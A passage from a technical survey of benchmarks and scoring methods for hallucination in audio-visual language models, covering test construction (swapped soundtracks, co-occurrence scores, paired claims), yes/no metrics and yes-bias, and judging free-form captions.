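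A more basic weakness of the matching questions is that the answer depends only on whether the soundtrack was swapped. A model could therefore learn to detect the edit, for example from an echo that doesn't suit the room, without working out what either input contains. Putting the original clips through the same editing software, with their own soundtracks restored, would at least prevent a model from using traces left by the software to tell the swapped clips from the originals.

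### Choosing a plausible absence

A test item about an absent sound or object is useful only if something makes the tested model likely to report it. To test for visual dominance, Leng and colleagues used LLaMA3 to extract sound sources from AudioCaps captions and InternVL2 to list the objects in the frames. They kept clips in which a visible object had no matching sound, then checked them by hand. To test for audio dominance, they looked for clips in which a sound had no matching visible object.

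The samples for the three categories of spurious correlations are based on the caption counts described earlier. Half concern things that are common overall, and half concern things that often appear together, such as trees and birdsong.

To check that such pairs really mislead models, they used a co-occurrence score. If *S*ᵢ is the set of captions that mention one thing and *S*ⱼ the set that mention another, the score for the pair is

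$$\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i|+|S_j|}$$

If 1,000 captions mention trees, 500 mention birdsong and 300 mention both, the score is 300/1,500, or 0.2. Two things that always appear together score 0.5, the maximum. Someone building a new test could use this score to choose objects that a model is likely to report even when they are absent.

The method depends on knowing the model's training data. Leng and colleagues counted captions in WebVid-10M, Auto-acd and AudioCaps, and a newer model trained on other data may have learned different associations. They also took test clips from these collections, so a model's training data may include a test clip and its caption. The tests cover a narrow range, because each published list of frequent objects or pairs has only about ten entries.

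To test language dominance, they used common sense instead of counts. They wrote down ordinary facts, such as "fish swim in water", and searched YouTube for videos that contradicted them. For the black banana mentioned earlier, the "yes" question asks about a black banana and the "no" question about a yellow one. A model that relies on common sense gets both wrong, while one that always says "yes" gets one right, so their scores differ.

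Most other CMM clips lack this symmetry, because their "yes" and "no" questions can be about unrelated things. People wrote the "yes" questions for the dominance categories by hand. If they tended to pick the most obvious sound or object, those questions will be easier than the "no" questions for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

### Using speech about something else

Talking is by far the most common event in AVHBench, with 389 mentions, but no question depends on what anyone says. For SVHalluc, Zhang and colleagues built items from the words themselves. They used the validation set of YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos in which people have marked the start and end of each step. They cut the videos into steps and transcribed the speech with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The items take six forms:

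| Question | Number | How the correct answer arises | How the wrong answer arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speech describe what is on screen? | 444 | "Yes" for the original speech, "no" for speech from another video | The model assumes that speech and picture belong together |
| Is this object visible? | 444 | "Yes" for an object in the picture | The speaker only mentions the object |
| Is this event visible? | 534 | "Yes" for an action and object that belong together on screen | The event joins an action from one modality to an object from the other |
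| Is the described event happening now? | 368 | "Yes" if the step is on screen close to the time of the speech | The step comes much earlier or later |
| Is the described event past, present or future? | 276 | The marked time of the step, relative to the speech | The model chooses one of the other two times |
| What is happening while the person speaks? | 339 | The step on screen at that moment | The model chooses the step the speaker mentions, or one from a different video |

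Mixed events combine details from the picture and the speech. Suppose the video shows someone putting eggs in a bowl while the speaker talks about cutting eggs and cucumber. Joining the action in the picture with the cucumber in the speech gives "put the cucumber in the bowl", which is false but plausible in a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues had a GPT model make these combinations and remove the absurd ones, since a tested model could reject an absurd event without watching the video. The filter didn't remove every clue, since Qwen3-Omni did well on this task even without the picture.

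A wrong answer in the last task helps show whether the speech misled the model, which a wrong "yes" or "no" doesn't. If the model chooses the step that the speaker mentioned, the speech probably misled it. If it chooses the step from a different video, it made some other mistake.

Cooking videos take less work to label because the timing is already annotated, and swapped speech sounds less strange when every speaker is giving cooking instructions. But all the items come from one subject, and the labels have weaknesses like those in AVHBench. The GPT model's visibility labels were based on written annotations, so a bowl in the background that no annotation mentions could be labelled as not visible. The time questions need a limit on how many seconds apart speech and action can be and still count as simultaneous, and cases near that limit are best left out.

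Zhang and colleagues removed clips with very short speech or with general remarks such as "this looks great", and people checked the rest. They also cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's results as evidence of quality. This is convincing for the question about the speech as a whole, which the model got right 93% of the time. On past, present and future it got only 54%, where guessing would get 33%, and the low score could be due to difficult questions, wrong labels or both.

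### Changing the claim instead of the clip

A tester can avoid the strangeness of swapped soundtracks by leaving the recording intact and changing only the question's description of it. Dong and colleagues did this for OmniHalluc-L, which uses 638 long videos totalling about 257 hours. They divided each video into 100-second windows, with a new one starting every 50 seconds, so a 25-minute video produces 29 windows. Because the windows overlap, any event of up to 50 seconds falls entirely within at least one of them, and a spoken sentence cut off at the end of one window is complete in the next.

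The sound in each window was described without the picture, and vice versa, because an annotator who sees a dog while listening may write "a dog barks" based on the picture alone. The answer key would then contain the error the test is supposed to detect. The drawback is that neither description records how the sound and picture are related. Someone who only hears a bang may not be able to tell that it came from a door. The next step has to connect the two, so mistakes are most likely there.

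In that step, Dong and colleagues wrote their pairs of true and false claims, 1,800 in all, divided into eight subtypes. For example, if the true claim is that a siren starts after the woman crosses the street, the false one could be that it starts before she crosses.

People then checked that the video supported the true claim, that the false claim was plausible and wrong only because of the changed relation, and that the wording didn't give the answer away. The model receives one claim at a time, with no indication that it is paired with another. It gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs.

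Dong and colleagues also looked for clues in the wording by giving the claims to Qwen models without any video or sound. They report that the models scored far below 25%, but don't give the exact scores. This is limited evidence that the wording contains no clues, because the twins differ by only a few words, and a model with nothing else to go on will often give both the same answer and fail the pair. The result shows only that these models didn't find a clue. Training a simple classifier to tell true claims from false ones by their wording would be a more demanding check.

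Outsiders can't run that check and count the wrong labels, because the public release leaves out the claims, labels and video identifiers. Withholding them makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

### When one modality is enough

Selvakumar and colleagues object that a model can often answer AVHBench's questions from sound or picture alone, so the benchmark doesn't require it to combine the two. They add that the misleading modality isn't misleading enough, because removing the video left average accuracy on the questions about sound almost unchanged.

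The objection is correct about what the questions require, but two of the three question types are designed that way. A model needs only the audio to answer whether a dog is barking in it. The picture is a distraction, and the question tests whether the model can ignore it. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a broader test of audio-visual models with similar hallucination tasks, argues that the extra modality is there to introduce an inconsistency, and that removing it leaves an ordinary question about one modality. Most of the models tested did better without it, which suggests that the distraction had been hurting their performance. Kim and colleagues found the same with several models, including VideoLLaMA2, whose accuracy on the questions about sound rose from 74% to 80% without the video.

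Errors are easier to trace when the soundtrack alone settles the answer. If a model answers such a question correctly without the picture but incorrectly with it, the picture is the likely cause. Errors on questions that need both sound and picture have more possible causes. A model that fails to say which of two visible dogs is barking might have misheard the bark, missed a moving mouth or failed to connect the two.

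A model should be able to answer a question about sound from the soundtrack. If it can answer reliably from the picture alone, or from the wording, the item is faulty. The objection about weak distractions also stands, because a picture that changes no answers can't reveal interference. AVHBench is a weak test of whether a model can join sound and picture correctly, since only its matching questions require both, and those have the problem with swapped clips. OmniHalluc-L is a better test of this, because the best video-only model that Dong and colleagues tested got 31% of the pairs right, not far above guessing.

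*EvaOmni* (2026), another audio-visual benchmark, looks for faulty items by giving models only the text, only the picture or only the sound. Its developers ran two models twice under each condition and counted the questions answered correctly in all four runs. They warn that a question models can answer this way isn't necessarily flawed, and that the rates don't give the share of bad questions.

The method needs an adjustment for yes/no items. Four independent guesses are all correct one time in 16, and models with a strong yes-bias will be right in all four runs whenever the correct answer is "yes". It is safer to flag an item only when the models also correctly answer a version with the opposite answer, such as the same question about a clip in which the dog does bark.

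### Checklist for one new item

Suppose the new item shows a silent dog and asks, "Is the dog barking in the audio?"

1. Name the modality in the question, and make sure that "the dog" can only mean the one on screen.
2. Have one person list the sounds without watching and another list the visible objects without listening. Don't rely on captions or automatic tags alone.
3. Check that the dog is clearly visible in the frames the model will actually receive.
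4. Choose an absence that the model has reason to doubt. A silent dog will do, but a silent bush won't.
5. Add a matching item with the opposite answer, preferably a similar clip in which the dog barks.
6. If the soundtrack is swapped, record where it came from and listen for anything that could pass for the dog. Put the matching clip through the same software.
7. Read a transcript of any speech. If someone mentions barking, decide whether the item is meant to test the effect of words.
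8. Give several models the question alone, and then the question with only the picture. If they reliably get both this item and its opposite right, rewrite it.
9. Confirm that a person can answer from the soundtrack alone. If not, the bark or its absence is too hard to hear.
10. Ask someone who hasn't seen the label to answer from the whole clip, and drop the item if they disagree with the label for a good reason.

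## Scoring yes-or-no answers

On a yes-or-no test, a model can accept a true claim, reject a false one, accept a false one (a hallucination) or reject a true one (a miss). The common measures combine the counts of these four outcomes differently, so the same answers can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### One set of answers, seven measures

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a matching false one, and the model judges the 200 claims one at a time. It accepts 95 true claims and rejects 5, and it accepts 60 false claims and rejects 40.

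| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers / all answers | 135/200 = 67.5% |
| "Yes" rate | "yes" answers / all answers | 155/200 = 77.5% |
| Perception accuracy (also called recall) | true claims accepted / all true claims | 95/100 = 95% |
| Hallucination resistance | false claims rejected / all false claims | 40/100 = 40% |
| Precision | true claims accepted / all claims accepted | 95/155 = 61.3% |
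| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 74.5% |
| Strict-pair accuracy | pairs with both answers right / all pairs | 35% to 40% |

An accuracy of 67.5% hides the fact that the model accepted more than half of the false claims. When a test has as many true claims as false ones, accuracy is the average of perception accuracy (PA) and hallucination resistance (HR), so a model with 67.5% on each would have the same accuracy. Many papers publish only accuracy and the "yes" rate, but on a balanced test that is enough to recover the other two:

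$$\mathrm{PA}=\mathrm{Acc}+Y-\tfrac12,\qquad \mathrm{HR}=\mathrm{Acc}-Y+\tfrac12$$

Here *Y* is the "yes" rate. In the example, 67.5 + 77.5 − 50 gives 95, and 67.5 − 77.5 + 50 gives 40.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it does not include the 40 correct rejections. That makes it an odd choice for measuring hallucination, where correct rejections matter most. It also depends on which answer the tester treats as positive. With "no" as the positive answer, the same model has an F1 of 55.2%, and the average of the two F1 scores is 64.8%.

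The phrase "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous. The model's 60 wrong acceptances are 60% of the false claims, 39% of the claims it accepted and 30% of all its answers. The 60% figure, which is 100% minus hallucination resistance, is the most useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how many true claims the test contains. If only 100 of 1,000 questions had the answer "yes", the same model would correctly accept 95 claims and wrongly accept 540, so the share of accepted claims that were false would rise from 39% to 85%. Someone searching a large archive for rare sounds could therefore get mostly false matches from a model that looked acceptable on a balanced test.

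For strict-pair accuracy (SPA), the tester also needs to know which claims belong together. Dong and colleagues define it for *N* pairs as

$$\mathrm{SPA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,r_i$$

where *a*ᵢ is 1 if the model accepts the true claim in pair *i* and 0 otherwise, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if it rejects the false twin and 0 otherwise. In the example the model rejected 40 twins, so it can't have more than 40 pairs right. It missed five true claims, and at worst all five belong to those 40 pairs, which leaves 35. In general,

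$$\max(0,\ \mathrm{PA}+\mathrm{HR}-1)\ \le\ \mathrm{SPA}\ \le\ \min(\mathrm{PA},\ \mathrm{HR})$$

### Scores that need no clip

A model that always says "yes" and one that flips a coin both ignore the clip, which makes them useful reference points.

| | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" rate | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | Strict-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 67.5% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 95% | 40% | 35–40% |
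| Always "yes" | 50% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The model that always says "yes" scores well above the coin-flipper on F1 and only eight points below the example, but it ranks last on strict-pair accuracy. A guesser that says "yes" with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. A strict-pair score well below 25% therefore usually means that the model gives the same answer to both twins.

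A model that says "yes" to every claim may still have used the clip. Suppose its "yes" logit exceeds its "no" logit by 2.0 for every true claim and by 0.5 for every false twin. The model scores zero on pairs, although the size of the gap separates true claims from false ones perfectly. If a tester counted a "yes" only when the gap was at least 1, the score would rise to 100%. Strict-pair accuracy measures the answers a user would get, so a low score can come from a badly placed threshold as well as from poor audio or visual perception. Testers who move the threshold should choose it on different items from the ones they use for scoring.

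### Yes-bias in the 2024 results

Early audio-visual models were strongly biased toward answering "yes". The models discussed here are long out of date, but their scores show how the measures work on real answers.

In AVHBench, Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to 99.9% of the questions about what was visible and to all of the questions about what was making a sound. It also said that every soundtrack matched its video, which gave it an accuracy of 50.0% and an F1 of 66.7% on the matching task. Kim and colleagues found that OneLLM had the best accuracy on that task, 60.1%, but its F1 was only 64.6%, so ranking the models by F1 would put Video-LLaMA above it.

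CMM's audio-language items, which ask for example whether a whimpering dog is barking, show the bias in both directions. Leng and colleagues reported perception accuracy and hallucination resistance, from which accuracy follows:

| Model | Perception accuracy | Hallucination resistance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingGPT | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.0% | 14.5% | 54.3% |
| Reka-core | 25.0% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
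| VideoLLaMA2 | 77.5% | 94.0% | 85.8% |

Three of these models have close to 50% accuracy, but GroundingGPT answered yes to every question, while Reka-core answered no to most questions about sounds that were present. Leng and colleagues suggest that overconfidence or training on human preferences made some models answer yes too often, and that safety training made others answer no too often. They didn't test either explanation.

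The bias also depended on the question. On items about objects and events in silent video, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 91.0% for perception and 90.5% for resistance, so it had no general bias toward "yes". Similarly, when Kim and colleagues tested Gemini-Flash on AVHBench, it correctly rejected about 86% of the false claims about what was visible but only 31% of those about sound. When it received the soundtrack without the video, it still rejected only about 36% of the false claims about sound. The video therefore can't have caused most of those wrong answers, even though AVHBench classifies them as video-driven audio hallucination.

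A low score on those questions doesn't necessarily mean hallucination. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* starts from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni that got 61.9% of them right. That model recognized only 49.1% of the audible objects, so it must have correctly rejected about 75% of the silent ones. About two thirds of its errors were therefore missed sounds.

### Replies that are neither "yes" nor "no"

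In the AVHBench study, X-InstructBLIP got only 18.1% of the questions about visible things right, where guessing would get 50%. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model could tell true claims from false ones but usually gave the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues' appendix suggests a more mundane explanation. They counted an answer as wrong if the model gave no clear "yes" or "no" in five attempts. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so repeating a question would normally produce the same reply. The published figures fit this explanation. X-InstructBLIP is recorded as saying "yes" to 15% of the true claims and about 79% of the false ones, a pattern that no simple bias would produce. It would arise if the researchers recorded each unclear reply as the opposite of the correct answer. If the model was guessing whenever it did answer, about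 64% of its replies must have been unclear. Given the video alone, it said "yes" 94.8% of the time and scored 46.0%, so the problem appeared only when it received both inputs.

The same results also list X-InstructBLIP's recall on questions about sound as 38.5% and its accuracy as 16.3%. On a balanced test, accuracy must be at least half of recall, or 19.3% here, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. ChatBridge's recall equals its accuracy on each of the three tasks, as it would if its recall were averaged over "yes" and "no". Its F1 scores are therefore probably not comparable with those of the other models.

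Researchers also disagree about what makes a reply clear. Leng and colleagues told models to answer yes or no and looked only at how the reply began, while Kim and colleagues sorted unusual replies by hand. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I cannot see any dog in the video" begins with neither word. A person could reasonably read it as "no", but it could also mean that the model failed to process the video.

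*Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of how omni-modal models handle corrupted inputs, leaves unusable replies out of its accuracy figures instead of counting them as wrong. In one of its tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave usable answers to 266 of 273 items and the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 255. A model that got 70% of 255 usable answers right would have an accuracy of 70% by this method, but 65% if its 18 unusable replies were counted as wrong.

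Leaving out unusable replies allows a model to improve its score by refusing difficult questions. Counting them as wrong lowers hallucination resistance even though a model that says "I can't tell" has made no false claim. The best solution is to publish the number of unusable replies and calculate the score both ways. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* repeats one of its main comparisons with three ways of treating such replies, and the same method is ahead each time.

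### Reading logits or parsing text

With an open model, a tester can compare the logits for "yes" and "no" and take the higher one as the answer. This avoids unusable replies and also gives a measure of confidence. Dong and colleagues score the open models this way on OmniHalluc-L.

One drawback is that the model may not have been about to write either word. Suppose the most likely next token is "The", with a probability of 60%, followed by "No" with 25% and "Yes" with 15%. Comparing only the logits for "Yes" and "No" excludes "The" and gives "No" a probability of 62.5%. If the model had written freely, it might have produced "The dog is barking". A tokenizer can also have separate entries for "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front, so the tester has to decide which of them to read. Finally, a model that has learned to reason before it answers cannot do so.

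Companies that offer closed models often don't reveal the logits, so testers have to score the text of the reply. Dong and colleagues ignore capitalization and punctuation, and accept a reply only if it contains an unambiguous "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, they repeat the question up to three times and mark the answer wrong if it is still unclear. On OmniHalluc-L, only closed models can lose points for unclear replies. On the other hand, a closed model may have reasoned about the claim before answering. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 35 points between two models, but either could matter when the gap is small.

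Parsed answers can also vary from run to run, whereas answers read from the logits stay the same. The variation depends on the temperature, the number by which the model divides the logits before computing probabilities. A gap of +0.5 gives a 62% chance of "yes" at a temperature of 1, but 92% at 0.2, the setting that Leng and colleagues used. Low temperatures therefore make answers more repeatable, but they also turn a slight leaning toward "yes" into a "yes" on nearly every run.

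A paper should score all the results it compares in the same way. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction method that chooses between candidate answers by comparing their logits, but it uses the generated answer for the unmodified models. If an unmodified model sometimes gave an answer that wasn't permitted, part of the improvement could come from the answer format alone.

### Where unmodified models stand

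OmniHalluc-L has the most demanding scoring of the four tests in this section. The table shows strict-pair accuracy overall and for two of the test's eight subtypes. One is about who spoke at distant moments in a long video, and the other is about whether a person who appears later is the same one seen earlier.

| Model | Input | All pairs | Who spoke | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video and audio | 76.54% | 73.59% | 82.29% |
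| Gemini 3 Flash | Video and audio | 67.83% | 65.61% | 81.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Video and audio | 41.55% | 40.28% | 48.44% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Video and audio | 36.22% | 24.31% | 37.82% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Video and audio | 32.06% | 22.57% | 34.72% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Video only | 30.79% | 18.06% | 46.88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video only | 26.33% | 19.10% | 38.34% |

Qwen3-VL-32B takes no audio input, yet it scores within 1.3 points of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Qwen3-VL-32B is newer and larger. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores about six points lower than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is from the same generation. Still, a score of around 31% is weak evidence that a model has used the soundtrack.

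The subtypes are more informative. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct beats Qwen3-VL-32B by 22 points on questions about who spoke, but by less than two on whether a person is the same, which a model can often judge by sight. The questions about speakers are therefore a better test of whether a model uses the audio. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on both subtypes but still fails nearly one pair in four overall.

A model that gets 41.55% of pairs right on OmniHalluc-L could have answered as many as 70.8% of the individual claims correctly, so OmniHalluc-L scores aren't directly comparable with accuracy on AVHBench or CMM.

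SVHalluc, the test built on speech in cooking videos, shows that yes-bias persists in newer models. Zhang and colleagues published accuracy and recall for its four yes/no tasks. Hallucination resistance can be calculated from these because the correct answers are evenly split between yes and no. Each cell gives perception accuracy, then resistance.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni |
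|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speech describe what is on screen? | 97% / 90% | 100% / 10% | 86% / 69% |
| Is this object visible? | 96% / 76% | 97% / 62% | 87% / 75% |
| Is this event visible? | 93% / 64% | 100% / 49% | 99% / 45% |
| Is the described event happening now? | 89% / 81% | 100% / 2% | 49% / 51% |

Qwen3-Omni accepts nearly every true claim, and almost all its errors come from accepting false ones. When the speech comes from a different video, it still says nine times out of ten that the speech describes what is on screen. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Omni, is much more accurate on this question (78% against 55%). On whether the event is happening now, both models are about as accurate as guessing. Their F1 scores, 67% and 50%, differ only because one says "yes" almost every time and the other about half the time.

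Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leads on most of SVHalluc, accepts about a third of the false mixed events. The two remaining tasks offer three choices, so guessing scores 33%. None of the open models beats that score when asked whether the event is past, present or future. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 69% when asked what is happening while the person speaks, compared with 62% for Qwen3-Omni and 53% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

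Sun and colleagues report the most recent side-by-side figures for several open models on AVHBench and CMM, and they also ran SVHalluc. All the figures are accuracies of unmodified models.

| Model | CMM (dominance questions) | AVHBench, sound | AVHBench, visible things | SVHalluc, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 77.3% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| OmniVinci | 82.4% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 50.9% |
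| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 78.0% | 73.4% | 80.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4% | 73.0% | 80.4% | 64.7% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first three columns and about 46% on SVHalluc, where some tasks have three choices. OmniVinci scores highest of the four on CMM but only five points above guessing on SVHalluc. The two Qwen models change order from test to test, with the smaller one almost ten points ahead on CMM. A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for calling one model less prone to hallucination than another.

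The CMM column covers only the 800 questions about visual and audio dominance, a third of the benchmark. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) uses the same 800. This subset is sensible for studying cross-modal errors, but it leaves out the audio-language items on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did so badly, so the results can't be compared with Leng and colleagues' overall scores. Accuracy alone also doesn't show whether the errors are hallucinations or misses. The AVHBench figures are uncertain too, because the starting scores on the sound questions that *Seeing What Should Be Heard* collects from other papers building on Qwen2.5-Omni range from 66.7% to 77.4%.

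Successive Gemini models have improved on the two hallucination tasks in *AVI-Bench*. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores rose from 85.2% to 86.4% on one task and from 62.8% to 80.8% on the other. None of the results in this section covers Gemini 4 or the latest Qwen models. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash does better than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on several general audio-visual tests, including OmniVideoBench, where the score rose from 53.8 to 63.4. That is a reason to expect better perception, but not necessarily better resistance to false claims. Qwen3-Omni was newer than Qwen2.5-Omni, yet it accepted speech from the wrong video much more often.

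## Scoring free descriptions of what is seen and heard

A yes/no test covers only the claims that the tester thought of. When a model is asked to "describe what you see and hear", its answer may include claims that no tester would have listed. Selvakumar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni a video of a helicopter over a city, with a soundtrack of a child talking and a baby crying. When the model was asked what it could hear, its answer included a helicopter, with a sound described as "clear and distinct", and music. A tester might well have thought to ask about the helicopter, but probably not about music.

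Free descriptions are harder to score because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. Two correct descriptions of the same clip may share few words, and one may contain three claims while the other contains thirty. The scorer has to find the claims, work out which modality each one is about, and check them against a record of what the clip contains.

### Counting shared words

The oldest methods count the words that a description shares with reference captions. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), designed for machine translation, matches single words, including different forms of a word and synonyms. Its score combines the share of the candidate's words that match, the share of the reference's words that match, and a measure of word order. *CIDEr* (2014), designed for image captions, compares sequences of one to four words with a set of references. It gives more weight to sequences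 that are rare in the whole collection, so "siren" counts for more than "there is".

Neither measure checks whether a sentence is true. Suppose the reference is "A woman walks a silent dog past a blue car while a siren wails", and a model writes the same sentence with "barking" instead of "silent". Thirteen of the 14 words still match, and so do seven of the 11 four-word sequences, although the model has invented the barking. The description "Somebody is out with a quiet pet, and an emergency vehicle can be heard" contains nothing false but would score much lower.

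GAVIE scores descriptions using a language model's judgment instead of word counts. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced it for images. GPT-4 rates each answer for relevancy (whether it follows the instruction) and for accuracy. The ratings agreed with those of three human experts. The scores varied over five runs, but each stayed within the same grade.

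Kim and colleagues used all three measures for the captioning task in AVHBench, which has 1,106 reference captions of one sentence each. They adapted GAVIE by giving GPT-4 the reference and the models' answers, and asking for accuracy scores from 0 to 10. The models are old, but the results show how little the measures agree:

| Model | METEOR | CIDEr | GAVIE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBridge | 13.7 | 33.1 | 4.69 |
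| ImageBind-LLM | 11.5 | 16.0 | 3.35 |
| X-InstructBLIP | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.83 |
| PandaGPT | 11.7 | 14.1 | 2.70 |
| Video-LLaMA | 14.0 | 9.5 | 2.29 |
| OneLLM | 5.4 | 28.8 | 1.47 |

Video-LLaMA ranks first on METEOR and fifth on the other two metrics. OneLLM ranks second on CIDEr and last on the others. When Kim and colleagues trained Video-LLaMA on their own data, its GAVIE accuracy rose from 2.29 to 3.82 while its METEOR score fell from 14.0 to 12.2, so someone looking only at METEOR would have concluded that the training had failed.

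GAVIE has its own weakness in this setting because each reference combines what is seen and what is heard in one sentence. One begins "As a duck quacks, the sun peeks through the clouds". It doesn't indicate whether the duck is visible, so GPT-4 has no basis for marking "I can see a duck" right or wrong.

### Separate references for sound and picture

Selvakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate audio and visual references. They used 500 AudioCaps clips, half with swapped soundtracks. For each clip, the audio reference was a human-written caption, and the visual reference was GPT-4.1's description of the picture, corrected where necessary.

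The judge is Qwen3-32B, a text-only language model. One prompt contains the tested model's description and the audio reference, with instructions to ignore anything about the picture and to penalize invented sounds. A second prompt is the equivalent for the picture. Both include graded examples and request a score between 0 and 1 with a reason. In one clip, a dog chases a chicken around a yard. With the original soundtrack, the tested model's description included barking, growling and clucking, and the judge gave it 0.8 for audio because it omitted a man's laugh. With a soundtrack of only keyboard typing, the model's output described the dog's barking as the main sound, and the judge gave it 0.

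Qwen2.5-Omni's audio score fell from about 60% on the ordinary clips to 23% on the swapped ones, a relative drop of 62%, although the paper gives 56% as the maximum. MiniCPM-o 2.6 and VideoLLaMA 2.1 also did badly on the swapped clips, scoring 22% and 34%. These scores measure only what the models wrote, and the models' internal layers contained more information about the soundtrack than their descriptions did.

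To check the judge, two graduate students rated 200 of the descriptions, half of them from swapped clips. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the judge's scores was 0.816 for audio and 0.732 for video, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Those figures are good, but they don't rule out errors. A rank correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a judge that took 0.2 off every score would do equally well. If the correlation covers all 200 descriptions together, part of it may come from the easy contrast between ordinary and swapped clips. The students also worked from the written references and never watched or listened to the clips. Their ratings show that the judge scores captions much as a person does, but they can't reveal mistakes in the references.

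The scores for sound and picture aren't on the same scale either. The video prompt accepts an accurate description that gives only the main details, but the audio prompt has no such rule. One graded example in the video prompt is also faulty, because its explanation mentions snow patches that appear in neither the caption nor the reference. These problems probably don't explain a 37-point fall in audio scores from the same judge, but a difference of three or four points between two models would mean little.

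### Checking one claim at a time

*OmniCapBench* (2026) argues that a single score for a whole caption hides local errors. A score of 0.5, for example, doesn't show whether the model missed sounds or invented them. The paper also argues that the conclusions can change with the choice of judge.

The alternative is to label every claim, as Yang and colleagues did for OmniHallu-Bench, released in September 2026. Its comprehension tasks, in which a model describes an image, a video or a sound recording, make up 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-4.1 split the descriptions into claims, averaging 4.2 per image, 5.6 per video and 3.5 per recording. Three annotators checked the split and then marked each claim as hallucinated or not. The benchmark covers four types of hallucination: objects (35%), attributes (25%), events (25%) and relations (15%).

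The three annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.89 for images, 0.86 for video and 0.83 for audio. Yang and colleagues then dropped every sample on which the annotators disagreed, about 24% of the total. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes many of the hardest cases.

They report a hallucination rate of 39.2% for the comprehension tasks but do not say whether it is a share of descriptions or of claims. It is probably a share of descriptions, because weighting the rates for the two halves of the benchmark by number of samples reproduces the published overall rate of 42.8%, while weighting them by number of claims gives about 42.4%. The difference matters because a description with four or five claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, has a nearly 40% chance of containing a false claim. The rate also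 depends on which models and samples the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often a current model hallucinates.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, which works in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 splits the description into claims.
2. Other models check each claim against the input itself. For images, an object detector looks for the named objects and three vision models judge everything else. Three video models or three audio models do the same for the other inputs, and the majority wins.
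3. GPT-5.2 reads the votes and the evidence and decides on a final label.

The models in the second step have access to the picture or sound, unlike Qwen3-32B in the previous method, but they are still far from reliable. The average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and true claims was 83% on images, 77% on video and 74% on audio. On audio, the detector found 72% of the hallucinated claims, but 24% of the claims it flagged were true. Voting doesn't help when all three audio models misidentify the same sound. With GPT-4.1 in the last step, the audio score fell to 67.6%, barely above the 66.3% that Qwen2-Audio, one of those three models, got by checking claims alone. Most of the improvement on audio therefore depended on the stronger model in the last step.

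Because OmniHallu-Bench tests one modality at a time, the detector's scores don't cover cross-modal hallucination. Someone could adapt the method by sending claims about sound to audio models and claims about the picture to vision models. A claim such as "the siren comes from the blue car" would still need a checker that can use both the sound and the picture.

*OmniCapBench* tests such links by having the model fill in a structured list instead of writing prose. The list contains the people and objects, the shots, and the audio events with their times. Fixed rules check whether these parts fit together, and a language model then compares only the matching entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 63% for finding audio events and 51% for linking them to the right shots, while Qwen3-Omni-Instruct had 42% and 13%. This method locates errors well, but a model filling in a form isn't volunteering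 claims as it would in an ordinary answer, and the format may cause some of its errors.

### One caption scored by hand

The helicopter caption is short enough to score without any software. According to Selvakumar and colleagues, the picture shows a helicopter over a city, and the soundtrack contains only a child speaking and a baby crying. The caption makes seven claims:

| Claim | About | Verdict |
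|---|---|---|
| A helicopter is audible | Sound | Wrong modality (it is visible but silent) |
| It is flying over a city | Picture | Supported |
| It is moving from left to right | Picture | Uncheckable |
| City buildings are in the background | Picture | Supported |
| The helicopter's sound is clear and distinct | Sound | Contradicted |
| A child is speaking | Sound | Supported |
| Music is playing | Sound | Contradicted |

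Three of the seven claims (43%) are false. The question was about sound, and three of the four claims about sound (75%) are false. The model also missed one of the two sounds on the soundtrack, the crying baby, but this omission is counted separately.

The share of false claims depends on decisions that a scorer should write down in advance. For example, the remark that the sound is "clear and distinct" only elaborates on the first claim. If the two count as one, the share falls to two out of six.

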